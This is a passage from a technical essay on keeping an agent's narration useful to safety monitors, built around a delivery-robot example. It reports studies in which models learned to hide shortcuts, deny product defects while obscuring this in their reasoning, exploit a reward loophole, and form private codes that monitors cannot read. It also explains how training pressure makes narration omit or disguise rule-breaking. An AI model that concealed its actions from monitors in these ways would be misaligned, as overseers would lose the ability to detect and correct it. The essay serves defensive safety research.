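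In a text-first agent, masking removes task-reward training that can make the text useful to the planner, so the planner may learn to work without the text. The builder could instead train the text on the task reward and exclude only judgments of the text itself. The agent would then be open to the problem Yan and Hewitt found, in which a faulty task reward made the reasoning uninformative even though nobody had graded the reasoning.

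### Training the narrator first

Masks and stop-gradients depend on code that somebody may later change. A frozen narrator is easier to verify because its weights should stay identical from one day to the next. The builder of a text-after agent could proceed in this order:

1. Train the planner and freeze it.
2. Run it on many trips, including some with known shortcuts, and save the plan logs.
3. Train the narrator on accurate descriptions of those logs, before any monitor has judged its output.
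4. Freeze the narrator and record a checksum, a short code computed from the weights that will almost certainly differ if any of them change.
5. Connect the monitor.

Getting accurate descriptions for step 3 is a separate problem, and rewards for accurate narration are one answer to it.

Choosing among narrators can bring the pressure back even though nobody trains the narrator after step 4. Suppose the builder makes ten narrators that differ only in random seed and mention between 60% and 90% of the crossings. If the robot crosses on 20% of trips and the monitor catches 90% of mentions, the monitor flags between 10.8% and 16.2% of trips, depending on the narrator. An engineer who installs the narrator with the lowest flag rate has picked the one that leaves out the most crossings.

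### One text for monitors, another for users

Customers want a short, polite message, and the company will want to use their ratings to improve it. The safety staff want to know where the robot went. The agent can write a user text for customers to rate and a separate monitor text, which nobody scores, for the safety staff.

The monitor text can be long and clumsy, and the length may help. OpenAI found that language models became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. A monitor that is still unsure can also ask follow-up questions. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that asking models such questions and showing the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply improved monitorability. A text-after narrator would need access to the plan log to answer them, since otherwise it could only elaborate on its earlier text.

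Pressure on the user text can still reach the monitor text.

| Route | How it happens | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Customers dislike mentions of the yard, and training makes them rarer in both texts | Use a separate model for each text |
| One text feeds the other | A monitor text that omits the yard leads to a better-rated user text | Write both from the plan log, and apply ratings only to the user text |
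| Shared training data | The next narrator learns from an archive that mixes the two texts | Store them separately and train the monitor's narrator only on its own kind |

Separate weights alone do not close the second route. Suppose one model writes the monitor text, another turns it into a customer message, and the trainer applies the customer's rating to both. When the monitor text mentions the yard, the message is more likely to mention it too, which lowers the rating. Training then makes the monitor text less likely to mention the yard, even though the customer never sees that text.

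A reader commenting on Redwood Research's review suggested that fine-tuning a model on reasoning text could teach it that its reasoning should look nice, even if the text came from a model that was easy to monitor. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice. Still, it is a reason to keep awkward but accurate narrations when cleaning the robot's training set.

The user text may leave out the route, since a customer waiting for a parcel has little use for it, but it should not contradict the monitor text. If the monitor text includes a crossing and the user text includes "took the ring road", software can block the user text and alert the staff without scoring the monitor text.

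### Correcting the planner when the monitor finds a shortcut

Suppose the narration reveals a crossing that nobody knew about. The staff should first confirm it in the position record. They can then correct the planner in any of three places:

- **Its actions:** remove the yard from the map of places the robot may enter.
- **Its predicted outcomes:** reject any candidate route with a predicted position inside the yard.
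- **Its cost function:** subtract a fixed amount from the score of any route through the yard.

The yard route scored 0.91 and the ring road 0.74, so a penalty of 0.10 for using the yard would still leave it ahead at 0.81. A penalty of 0.30 would lower it to 0.61, but on another trip the yard might save more time and still score higher. A penalty suits places where the robot should go only when it has a good reason. Since the site's managers have closed the yard altogether, it makes more sense to remove it from the map.

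Whichever correction the staff choose, it has to apply to every crossing, including those the narrator never mentioned. Otherwise, the reward will again depend on the narration. Suppose the narrator's weights are frozen, and it mentions 90% of crossings through the main gate but only 10% of those through a gap in the fence, because its training data included few such trips. The trainer penalizes the planner by 1 for each crossing the narration mentions. If the shortcut gains the planner 0.17, the average reward is 0.17 − 0.90 = −0.73 for using the main gate and 0.17 − 0.10 = +0.07 for using the gap. The planner would learn to use the gap, and the disclosure rate would fall from 90% to 10% without any change to the narrator.

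This suggests that the narration is most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. Once the staff know about the yard, a few lines of code can find every crossing in the position record, and the trainer can use that result instead of the narration.

### When the monitor goes quiet

Engineers often try several fixes before one works. If they judge a fix by whether the monitor stops flagging trips, they are selecting for fixes that stop the flags, and a fix can do that without changing the route. For example, renaming the loading yard "sector 4" on the map could stop the flags, and so could dropping street names from the plan log to save space.

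Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose each attempted fix has a 10% chance of keeping the robot out of the yard, a 20% chance of only removing the yard from the text, and a 70% chance of doing nothing. The engineer stops at the first fix that quiets the monitor, and two times in three that fix will have changed only the text. The chance of having accepted such a fix rises from 20% after one attempt to 55% after five. This happens even though no gradient has updated the narrator, and each attempt may have looked reasonable by itself.

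The engineer can avoid this by accepting a fix only when the position record shows fewer crossings. It also helps to write down the evidence for accepting each fix. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and these notes would show when a series of small decisions had relied on the flag rate.

Even good fixes leave in place the shortcuts that the narration did not reveal, so after ten fixes the staff should rely less on a monitor that flags nothing than they did at the start.

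### Checks for accidental exposure

A builder who decides to keep the narration out of the reward still has to check that it is out. Anthropic noticed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to the reward, then did so again and didn't notice for a long time. Redwood Research argues that the company should have reworked its development process after the earlier error. OpenAI found its own accidental exposures by building an automatic scan and running it on past training runs.

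For the delivery robot, a scan could begin with the reward code, tracing every variable that enters a score back to its origin. It should also save the exact prompt that each judge receives after the software has filled in the blanks, because a template that contains only the word "transcript" doesn't show whether the narration is included. The builder can add a unique random code to each narration in a test run and search all the saved prompts for it. Any match shows that narration reached a judge. The search would miss a paraphrased narration if the paraphrase dropped the code, as it probably would.

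A marker phrase can catch some of what the search misses. Before the test, the builder teaches the narrator to end about 10% of its texts with a harmless phrase, such as "end of trip note". In a copy of the training run, the builder then has every automated judge add a point wherever that phrase appears. If the narration is hidden from the judges, the phrase should stay at about 10%. Without the extra point, it would probably stay there even if every judge could see the narration.

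With 2,000 narrations before training and 2,000 after, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95 percentage points. A rise from 10% to 13% would be good evidence of exposure, while a rise to 11% could easily be due to chance. No published trial of this check seems to exist, so the builder should first expose the text on purpose in a small run and confirm that the phrase becomes more common.

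If a judge has already seen the narration, the builder can measure how much it affected the scores by having the same judge score the same trips with and without it. Redwood Research's reviewer proposes dividing the average difference between such scores by the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 2 points and the narration typically moves a score by 0.02 points, or 1% of that. If effects add up in proportion, as the reviewer roughly assumes, training on a million such trips would change the narration about as much as training on 10,000 trips in which only the narration affected the score. That could be plenty to teach a narrator to leave out one place name. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against the assumption, but thought that the leading companies' training teams probably know much more about it.

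The builder should repeat these checks whenever somebody edits a judge, a prompt or the format of the robot's reports. For a frozen narrator, comparing checksums takes seconds and shows whether the weights have changed, but not whether the prompt has.

### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI bases its policy against grading reasoning on what its researchers saw in an earlier generation of models. Those models often openly stated their intent to cheat, in phrases like "Let's hack", and a second language model could flag these statements. But OpenAI warned that strong direct supervision of a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.

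Google has reported evidence for the same concern. In its safety report, as Cheng quotes it, Google interprets the comparison run as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning had reduced mentions of shortcuts.

OpenAI still monitors its models, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system it applies to its own internal use of them. Probes first read a model's activations, then a reviewing model checks its activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates, and OpenAI considers it part of the work to avoid giving agents any incentive to obfuscate or evade. The delivery robot's staff could follow the same principle by using a flag to stop a trip or open an investigation, but not to calculate the reward.

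OpenAI's policy covers the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a narration would normally count as an answer. Someone who builds a narrator on a purchased language model therefore has to write a separate rule for the narration.

The rule has not been enough to keep reasoning text informative, and Pachocki and colleagues expect models' reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as the models get smarter. Redwood Research's reviewer thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on preventing training on the reasoning, because habits trained into answers can spill over into it and models can inherit habits from older models. The builder of a hybrid agent has more control over both effects. A narrator with its own weights and training data can't pick up habits from the planner or the customer-message model, so isolation should protect its text better than it protects a language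 model's reasoning.

### What the builder gives up

Isolation removes a reason to leave things out, but it does not make the narration accurate. In the earlier example, the narration covered 160 of 200 crossings before any training on the monitor's verdicts. Even if isolation works perfectly, the narration will still cover only 160. The other 40 will stay hidden until somebody improves the narrator or finds them in another way. The narration may also ramble, misname a street or give a reason the planner never used, and the builder can't use the monitor's scores to correct these faults.

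A frozen narrator also goes out of date. Suppose an update teaches the planner to cut through the staff car park, which never appeared in the narrator's training. The narrator may call it the ring road because that is the closest match in its training data. An update can cause worse errors if the narrator reads the planner's internal state directly, since a number that used to indicate the yard may now indicate something else, and the text will still sound fluent. A plan log with a fixed format and written place names reduces this risk. After each planner update, the builder can retrain the narrator from its original weights on fresh logs and measure its disclosure rate before installing it. This takes time, so a team in a hurry may skip it.

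The builder also loses a cheap training signal. A language model can judge every narration, while independent evidence may require more expensive sources such as cameras, site visits or expert reviewers. The delivery robot is an easy case because it already records its position. For an agent that negotiates contracts, there may be no equivalent record of whether it misled the other side, and its narration may be the only affordable evidence.

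Some scores on the text may be less harmful than others. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sorts rewards into "in-conflict", "orthogonal" and "aligned" to predict which ones make reasoning hard to monitor. In one experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips while an in-conflict penalty discouraged long reasoning. The model started abbreviating, and readers could no longer be certain what it was reasoning about.

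An eight-word limit on the robot's narrator would probably conflict with reporting the route, because mentioning the yard would leave less room to say that the parcel had arrived. A reward for correct spelling would be mostly unrelated to reporting the route. A penalty for alarming customers would conflict with disclosure on every trip through the yard. A builder who can't remove every score on the text should first remove those that are easier to earn when the narrator doesn't mention the yard.

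### Reading the plan itself

Staff can also learn about the yard from the plan log, without the narrator. A planner that works by search predicts where each candidate route will take the robot, and the log can store those positions. A rule can then stop any trip whose chosen route enters the yard before the robot sets off. Training the narrator cannot change the positions this rule checks. The log also shows that the planner had an acceptable alternative and rated the yard route 0.17 better, which nobody could learn from the position record.

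The rule catches only what it was written to detect. If the robot starts blocking a fire exit while it waits for a gate, a rule about the yard will not catch it, but the narration might include it. A search planner may also compare hundreds of routes, each with dozens of predicted positions, which is far more than a person can read for every trip. Because the rule and the narration catch different things, a builder who can run both should keep both.

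Predictions can come under optimization pressure too. Suppose the trainer penalizes the planner for predicted positions in the yard and lets that penalty update the world model. Training could then reduce the penalty by making the world model predict a path just outside the fence, while the robot still drove through the yard. The builder should train the world model only on what happened after each action, and keep the planner's penalty from changing the world model's weights. A planner that searches many routes can also find some where even a world model trained this way is wrong. Comparing predicted with recorded positions on the routes the planner chose would reveal both problems.

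Direct inspection works less well when people cannot read the predictions, and many learned world models predict the future as a long list of unlabeled numbers. The builder can train a decoder to turn those numbers into map positions and check its output against the position record. For facts that no instrument records, such as whether a worker had to jump out of the way, graders would have to judge the decoder by what they could see, so it would have the same weakness as Christiano and colleagues' reporter.

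Some planners don't predict outcomes. Alpamayo-R1's action network produces a path that software can compare with a map, but it doesn't list rejected alternatives or forecast what each would have caused. A builder using such a planner can check the path, but still needs a narrator that has learned to report accurately why the planner chose it.

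## Training a narrator to be informative about the plan

Isolation alone won't make the delivery robot's narration include the 40 unreported yard crossings. The builder also has to reward narrations for what they reveal about the plan, even when that information is unwelcome. This reward still puts optimization pressure on the narrator, but the pressure favors disclosure.

### Training on plan logs

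The simplest method is supervised training. The builder pairs each saved plan log with an accurate description and trains the narrator to give that description a high probability. For the delivery described at the start, the description might be "Crossed the loading yard, expecting six minutes. The ring road would have taken eleven." A short program can write such sentences from a log with named fields. A language model can then vary the wording, as long as software checks that the places and numbers are still right.

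The choice of trips matters as much as the wording. If the robot blocks a fire exit on one trip in 1,000, a random sample of 5,000 logs will contain about five examples. The builder can run the planner in simulated situations that provoke rare behavior and add those logs to the training set.

Supervised training also gives every token about the same weight. If two of a description's 30 tokens name the yard, they get only about a fifteenth of the weight, though the safety staff care about them most. The builder can give those tokens more weight, or follow the supervised stage with a reward based on what a reader can work out from the whole text.

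A log can include a reason only if the planner recorded it. If the planner adds up named terms for speed, risk and battery use, the log can list those terms for the narrator to report. But if the planner is a neural network that outputs a score of 0.91 in one step, there are no terms to list. Whoever writes the training descriptions may then add a plausible reason, such as "the yard was quiet", and the narrator will learn to add plausible reasons too. Until the builder has a way to check reasons, the descriptions should give the score without a reason for it.

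### Rewarding text that predicts the plan

A narration is informative if someone who reads it can predict the plan better than someone who hasn't. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) made this idea precise for language models using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

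An ideal monitor could guess from the prompt alone whether an output is a shortcut, then guess again after reading the model's reasoning. The researchers proved that reading the reasoning can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property the monitor is looking for, given the prompt. The gain is at most 20 percentage points if I is 0.02 in natural-log units, and zero if I is zero.

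Training on I directly would require naming the property in advance. The researchers instead used the mutual information between the text and the whole output, which needs no labels. This must be above zero for monitoring to help, but a value above zero doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, the robot's narration could reveal which side of the road the robot drove on but nothing about the yard. Text can also have high mutual information with the output if it is written afterward or simply quotes the output. A text-after narrator can therefore be honest and score well even though the planner never uses its words.

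In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues made this quantity the main reward in a separate stage of training. For each prompt x, the trainer samples n pairs of a reasoning text z and an output o. Pair i then earns

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the model's own probability and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The first logarithm uses the probability of the output after its own text. The second uses the average probability of the same output after each text in the group. A text earns a high score when it makes its own output much more probable than the other texts do.

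Nobody appears to have used this objective on a narrator that describes a separate planner, so applying it there is an extrapolation. The formula would also need to change, because a planner that never reads the narration chooses a route with the same probability regardless of the narration. The two logarithms would cancel, and every narration would score zero. The builder has to replace the planner's probabilities with those of a reader, a model that predicts the plan from the situation and the narration.

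In a simple example, an agent makes four trips from the same starting situation, two across the yard and two by the ring road, and each narration names the route. A plan here is a single choice, so its length can be ignored. For a trip across the yard, the reader gives the true plan a probability of 0.9 after each of the two narrations that mention the yard and 0.1 after each of the two that mention the ring road. The average over the four narrations is 0.5, so the trip's own narration scores ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If all four narrations read "Parcel delivered", the reader gives the true plan 0.5 after each one, and each scores ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

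Now keep three of the honest narrations and change only the one for the second yard trip.

| Narration of the second yard trip | Probability of the yard after reading it | Average over all four texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossed the loading yard" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| "Parcel delivered" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| "Took the ring road" | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.10 |

The omission scores below its group's average and the false statement scores far below it, so training makes both less likely. A penalty for flagged text would make them more likely.

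The comparison works only if the group contains different plans. A frozen planner may choose the same route whenever it faces the same situation, in which case four honest narrations of four crossings would all score zero. The builder could add narrations of routes the planner considered and rejected, or compare the reader's prediction with the one it makes before seeing any narration. If the reader expects a crossing on 20% of trips, naming the yard scores ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, while naming the ring road scores only ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12.

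That version rewards surprising facts most, which suits a safety monitor, but the reader must not learn to expect the robot's rule-breaking. Suppose the reader comes to assign a 95% probability to the robot going through the yard on an evening trip. A narration that raises this to 99% would earn a reward of only ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.04, so the narrator would have little incentive to report a shortcut that had become routine. Using a reader that assumes the robot obeys the site's rules avoids this problem.

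### Private codes

The earlier code, in which "a quiet trip" stood for a crossing, could also score 0.59 here. If the narrator wrote "a pleasant trip" after every trip by the ring road, a reader trained alongside it could learn the difference and give the true plan a probability of 0.9. A fixed outside reader that had never trained on this narrator's text would be unable to infer the plan from either phrase, so the narrator would score zero.

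Anwar and colleagues showed in their earlier paper why a model is a poor test of whether others can read its codes. They separated two sources of error in a monitor. It may mispredict which output a text leads to, or it may predict the output correctly but fail to recognize the shortcut. If the monitor uses the model's own probabilities, the first error disappears, because the monitor shares any code the model has. Such a monitor is good at reading the model's hidden meanings, but it can't show whether anyone else could read them.

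Since their reward does use the model's own probabilities, Anwar and colleagues limited how far training may change what a given text implies. The limit uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the outputs after a text with the starting model's probabilities after the same text. If "a quiet trip" originally led to the yard half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the divergence is

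(0.9 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0.1 − 0.5)²/0.5 = 0.64

The researchers allowed an average divergence of 0.4 in the main version of the test described below. When the measured divergence exceeds this limit, the trainer gives more weight to the limit and less to the information reward. This discourages new codes but doesn't rule them out.

The method has two other safeguards. It caps the scores in each group so that differences among the most informative texts don't affect training, which focuses instead on the least informative ones. It also applies the information reward only to the reasoning tokens and the divergence limit only to the output tokens.

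### A model that had learned to conceal shortcuts

To test the method, the researchers first made a model that hid its shortcuts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing tests it could see and for not raising the suspicion of a monitor that read its reasoning. Of three models trained this way, they picked the one that took the most shortcuts, which they counted as programs that passed the visible tests but failed the full set. They then trained this model to be informative, without rewarding it for solving the problems or avoiding suspicion, and tested the results on 192 new problems.

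| Model | Shortcuts | Correct solutions | Shortcuts flagged | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to conceal | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the information reward alone (3 runs) | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After the reward with the limit (5 runs) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the share of responses that took shortcuts fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor's recall, the share of shortcuts it caught, rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. The number of shortcuts that escaped the monitor fell from about 850 to about 170 per 1,000 responses. Without the limit, the model took even fewer shortcuts, but it often gave ordinary wrong answers instead, and the monitor raised false alarms on a fifth of the responses without shortcuts. With a budget of 1.0, recall averaged 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 11.8% and results varied widely between runs.

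Most of the improvement came from a change in behavior, as the model learned to write reasoning that led to honest programs. The researchers checked this by having each model write code from the other's reasoning. The concealing model solved 12.0% of problems from its own reasoning and 47.6% from the retrained model's. The retrained model solved only 10.8% from the concealing model's reasoning.

A text-after narrator can't improve an agent in that way, because the planner has already chosen the route. The change in recall is closer to what someone building a narrator could hope for, but the comparison isn't clean, because the shortcuts that remained after training differed from the earlier ones and may have been easier to spot. The monitor still missed more than six in ten shortcuts.

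Another test used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as a customer-support agent. Other researchers had trained such a model on documents about hiding product defects and about a monitor that could get it shut down. The model learned to deny defects and to obscure this in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduced the result. When a product had a defect, their model denied it in 55.6% of responses, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After training with the information reward and the limit, the model denied defects in 24.5% of responses, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials. The reasoning had become much more useful for catching the remaining denials, although the model's behavior had also changed, as in the earlier test.

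Training can make short text more informative while keeping it fairly short. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words, which lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was. Training with the information reward then recovered 56% of the lost rating on science questions while preserving 80% of the reduction in length. A builder whose narrator writes only a line or two would similarly have to choose how much length to allow.

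### Rewarding the monitor for being right

If the staff already know about the yard, they can use a simpler reward. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues gave a model +1 when the monitor's verdict on its reasoning matched the truth and −1 when it didn't. For the robot, the staff would get the truth from the position record.

This reverses the incentive in the earlier example, where the monitor flagged 90% of truthful mentions and nothing else. With the same monitor, a narration that mentions a crossing now earns 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 on average, while one that omits it always earns −1, so training would teach the narrator to mention the yard instead of leaving it out.

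This reward covers only the shortcuts that somebody has labeled. The information reward doesn't have this limit, and the researchers report that it preserved monitorability about as well as the labels did. They tested both while training the model against a monitor. One task set hard mathematics problems but gave any negative number the same reward as the correct answer. When trained against the monitor, the model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then exploit the loophole. Adding the information reward reduced both the exploitation and the misleading text. This is evidence that rewarding informative text can work despite some training pressure against it, at least when one network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

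### Making the agent use its own words

Another approach, from *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022), makes the agent depend on what it reports. It was motivated by a weakness in decoders, the networks that translate an agent's internal state into readable form. A decoder can show that the state contains a piece of information, but not that the agent uses it. For example, the robot's internal state might include the weather, and a decoder could report rain on every trip even if rain never affected the route.

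Feeding the report back into the agent as an input does little by itself, because the agent already has the same information in its memory and can ignore the report. In causal self-talk, at some moments during training, the researchers reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode but let it keep its latest report. The agent then has to get whatever it needs to know from that report.

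They tried three ways of training the agent after a reset:

- **Reward:** the agent continues the task and learns from how well it does.
- **Memory reconstruction:** the agent learns to restore the memory it would have had without the reset.
- **Policy distillation:** the agent learns to act as it would have acted without the reset.

The test was a game in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing an identical duck. Each duck had a nonsense label, such as "dax" or "gavagai", that the agent could read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent earned a reward for touching the duck it had been told to collect. The labels had only a 10% chance of being shuffled between rounds, so a good player had to remember where each label was. The messages described where the agent believed the labels were, and the researchers trained the content of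 these messages on the true locations.

Roy and colleagues then tested whether the agent went to the room its message named. They also replaced the message with one naming a random room and checked whether the agent went there instead. On the first test, ordinary decoders did about as well as causal self-talk. On the second, an ordinary decoder can't do better than chance, because its output doesn't affect the agent's actions, and feeding the output back to the agent improved the result only slightly. All three versions of causal self-talk improved it substantially when the messages were simple codes for the rooms. When the messages were sentences, training on reward worked best, policy distillation had a moderate effect, and memory reconstruction was hard to get working.

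Causal self-talk suggests a way to raise k, the penalty for misdescribing. If the robot's planner sometimes had to choose a route using only the narrator's message, it would miss the faster route whenever the message left out the open yard. But the planner would also have to get its map through the message, or it could find the yard without the narrator's help.

The method has not been tested on anything like a route plan. The messages in the duck experiment described beliefs about the world, while a safety monitor would also need to know the agent's goals and plans. The researchers also had to reset the agent's memory before replacing a message, so the experiment shows that the agent could use its messages, not that it relied on them when its memory was intact. They warn that training on reward may have worked so well because accurate messages helped the agent find ducks. The delivery robot's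 task doesn't guarantee that accurate messages will help, since "eastern connector" could guide the planner through the yard as well as "closed loading yard" would.

### Rewarding the right reasons

A reader can predict the route equally well from "Crossed the yard because it was quicker" and "Crossed the yard because the customer asked". The information reward would therefore give them similar scores, although at least one gives a false reason. A builder who wants the narrator to explain actions, rather than only describe them, needs evidence of what would have changed the planner's choice.

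Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, built a reward from that kind of evidence. They asked a language model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a word or hint added. In their example, the model has to say why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful, but if the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it might answer that Jordan wants to take credit.

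The model then explains its second answer. It gets a reward of 1 if it mentions the added word when the word changed the answer, or leaves it out when the word didn't, and 0 otherwise. The added word changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always mentions it gets no more reward than one that never does.

This setup resembles a text-after narrator more closely than most language-model experiments do, because the model makes its decision before writing the explanation and the reward applies only to the explanation's tokens. But the same network produces both, so training the explanation can also change later decisions.

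The researchers trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each. They measured the correlation between whether added text changed a model's answer and whether its explanation mentioned that text, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. The trained models reached 0.536 and 0.404 for single words placed in the question, and 0.664 and 0.607 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the examples are balanced and errors are equally common in both directions, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanation correctly reflects whether the text changed the answer about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

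The researchers also used supervised training to teach the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an addition had changed its decision. It got much better at this, but when asked to explain a decision, it still gave generic explanations that left the influence out. A narrator that can identify an influence when questioned therefore won't necessarily mention it in an explanation. This result doesn't count against training on plan logs, where the narrator practices writing the disclosure itself.

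The size of the gains is uncertain. The paper gives identical figures, to three decimals, for the two kinds of training on hints, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also used the original model's decisions to label which additions mattered, and didn't update the labels as training changed the model. Some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions drifting toward the old labels. Freezing the planner would remove this problem, because its choices would stay the same while the narrator learns.

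The training carried over better to new sets of questions than to new kinds of influence. One model trained on added words showed a correlation of 0.178 on hints. The other showed no transfer to hints, and training on hints did not transfer to added words. A narrator trained to report the effect of traffic might therefore fail to report the effect of a closed gate unless its training covered both.

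For the delivery robot, the builder can change one fact at a time and rerun the planner. If the builder removes the yard route's time advantage and the planner switches to the ring road, the time saving was a reason for crossing the yard, and the builder rewards the narrator for mentioning it. If the builder deletes the customer's request and the planner still chooses the yard, a narration that gives the request as the reason gets no reward.

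This test can miss reasons when either of two would be enough to decide the choice. Suppose the yard is both quicker and flatter, and either advantage would put it ahead of the ring road. Removing one leaves the choice unchanged, so the test would count neither as a reason and reward a narrator for mentioning neither. The builder can catch these cases by removing facts in pairs, or by measuring how much the yard's score falls rather than whether the choice changes.

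### Translating internal activity into text

Some planners have no useful log, and their reasons are encoded in long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words, so far mostly those of other language models. One approach, *LatentQA*, trains a decoder on a model's activations paired with questions and answers about them. Since nobody knows the true answers, the researchers generate approximate ones.

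The main stage of training for Anthropic's natural language autoencoders uses no answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. As with mutual information, a description does well if a reader can use it to recover what it describes.

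This reward doesn't explicitly require descriptions to be true or understandable to people, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test without saying so in its output, and other methods supported these findings. In another case, the translated activity of a cheating model was about avoiding detection. Such information would be useful to someone monitoring a planner for safety.

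However, the two networks learn together, so they can also develop a private code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with autoencoders built for a 7-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, the translator is normally trained on Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking. The researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting system rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its reading network had evidently learned to recover the activations from implausible text. Smaller changes to the guesses, such as adding irrelevant statements, did less damage.

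A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the text is true, and a builder would need independent checks before using such a tool on a planner. The problem could be worse for a planner than for a language model. A language model's activations come from processing words, and the translator starts as a copy of the same model. A network trained only to steer may represent "yard" and "ring road" in ways that a language model has never had to process.

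Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into such tools. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. According to the December update, translation into text is proving workable, and Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on it. But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For a hybrid agent, they would be a useful supplement to the narration and the plan log.

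### Can the narrator game the score?

The most serious objection to training a narrator for accuracy is that it may learn only to satisfy the measure of accuracy, just as training against a suspicious monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor. There is good evidence for this. The implausible autoencoder scored well on reconstruction, and Anwar and colleagues' unrestricted model had high recall partly because the monitor flagged many more responses of every kind. Foutter and colleagues rewarded driving models for text that predicted their own path, and the models even became slightly less consistent.

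Even with these failures, the two kinds of reward have different effects. A penalty for suspicious text favors omission even when the monitor is perfect, because a perfect monitor flags every honest report of a crossing. Improving the monitor therefore makes this problem worse or leaves it unchanged. A reward for informative text favors honesty when the reader is perfect. The narrator can gain by means other than honesty only where the reader makes mistakes, so improving the reader reduces the problem. This fits the distinction in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* between rewards that conflict with readable reasoning and rewards that agree with it.

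Because the reader's prediction has to match the plan log, a narrator gains nothing by falsely convincing the reader that the robot took the ring road. But it can still be rewarded for wording that leads the model reader to the truth and means nothing to people, such as an odd abbreviation that the model associates with the yard. Using several different readers would make this harder, because the same wording would have to work for all of them. It would be harder still if the builder changed the readers between training runs and included some people.

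A narrator could also list facts that make the route easy to predict, such as every turn, but leave out that the yard is closed. The reader would know the whole route, and the narrator would get a perfect score. The staff would benefit only if they or the monitor recognized the closed yard from the route. Failing to recognize it is the second kind of error that Anwar and colleagues identified, and training the narrator on route predictions can't remove it. The builder can also ask the reader direct questions, such as whether the robot entered a restricted area, and check the answers against the site map.

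Reasons are harder to protect, because rerunning the planner with a changed fact can check the narrator's explanation only for facts that the builder thought of and could change. If the planner's network scored the yard highly because of a pattern in the camera image that nobody has a name for, neither the log nor the reruns would contain it. Graders would again be judging reasons by how they sound, so in such cases the builder should teach the narrator to give the route and the score and say that the reason is unknown.

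## Testing whether the narration still tracks the planner

Neither isolation nor training on plan logs guarantees that the narrator reports what the planner does, so the builder has to measure it. An acceptance test for the delivery robot could run in this order:

1. Collect episodes in which the position record shows whether the robot crossed the yard.
2. Write down what will count as a mention of the crossing, and how large a fall in the disclosure rate will fail the narrator.
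3. Record the shortcut, disclosure and flag rates before and after each training stage.
4. Repeat the training with the same settings but no score on the text.
5. Change the text, the plan and the scene in turn, and see what else changes.

### Episodes with a known answer

If the robot crosses the yard on 20% of trips, the builder needs about 1,500 ordinary trips to get 300 crossings. At 2%, it would take 15,000. The builder can get them faster by simulating trips that make the planner more likely to cross, for instance by adding roadworks to the ring road. People who know the site should then judge whether each narration mentions the crossing. If the monitor judges this instead and doesn't recognize "the eastern connector" as a mention of the crossing, the disclosure and flag rates fall together, and the builder can't tell whether the narrator or the monitor caused the drop.

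Testing whether the narration reports what caused a crossing is harder. Suppose the builder marks some orders "urgent", and the robot crosses the yard on 80% of those trips but only 20% of the same trips without the mark. The robot would have crossed on some of the urgent trips anyway, and nobody can tell which. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what a tester can still conclude. The mark caused at least (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 = 75% of the crossings on urgent trips. Suppose the share is exactly 75%, and a reader detects the mark's influence in the narrations of 60% of the urgent crossings. If the mark caused every crossing where the reader detected it, the reader caught 0.60/0.75 = 80% of the crossings it caused. If the detections instead include all of the other 25%, the reader caught only (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 47%.

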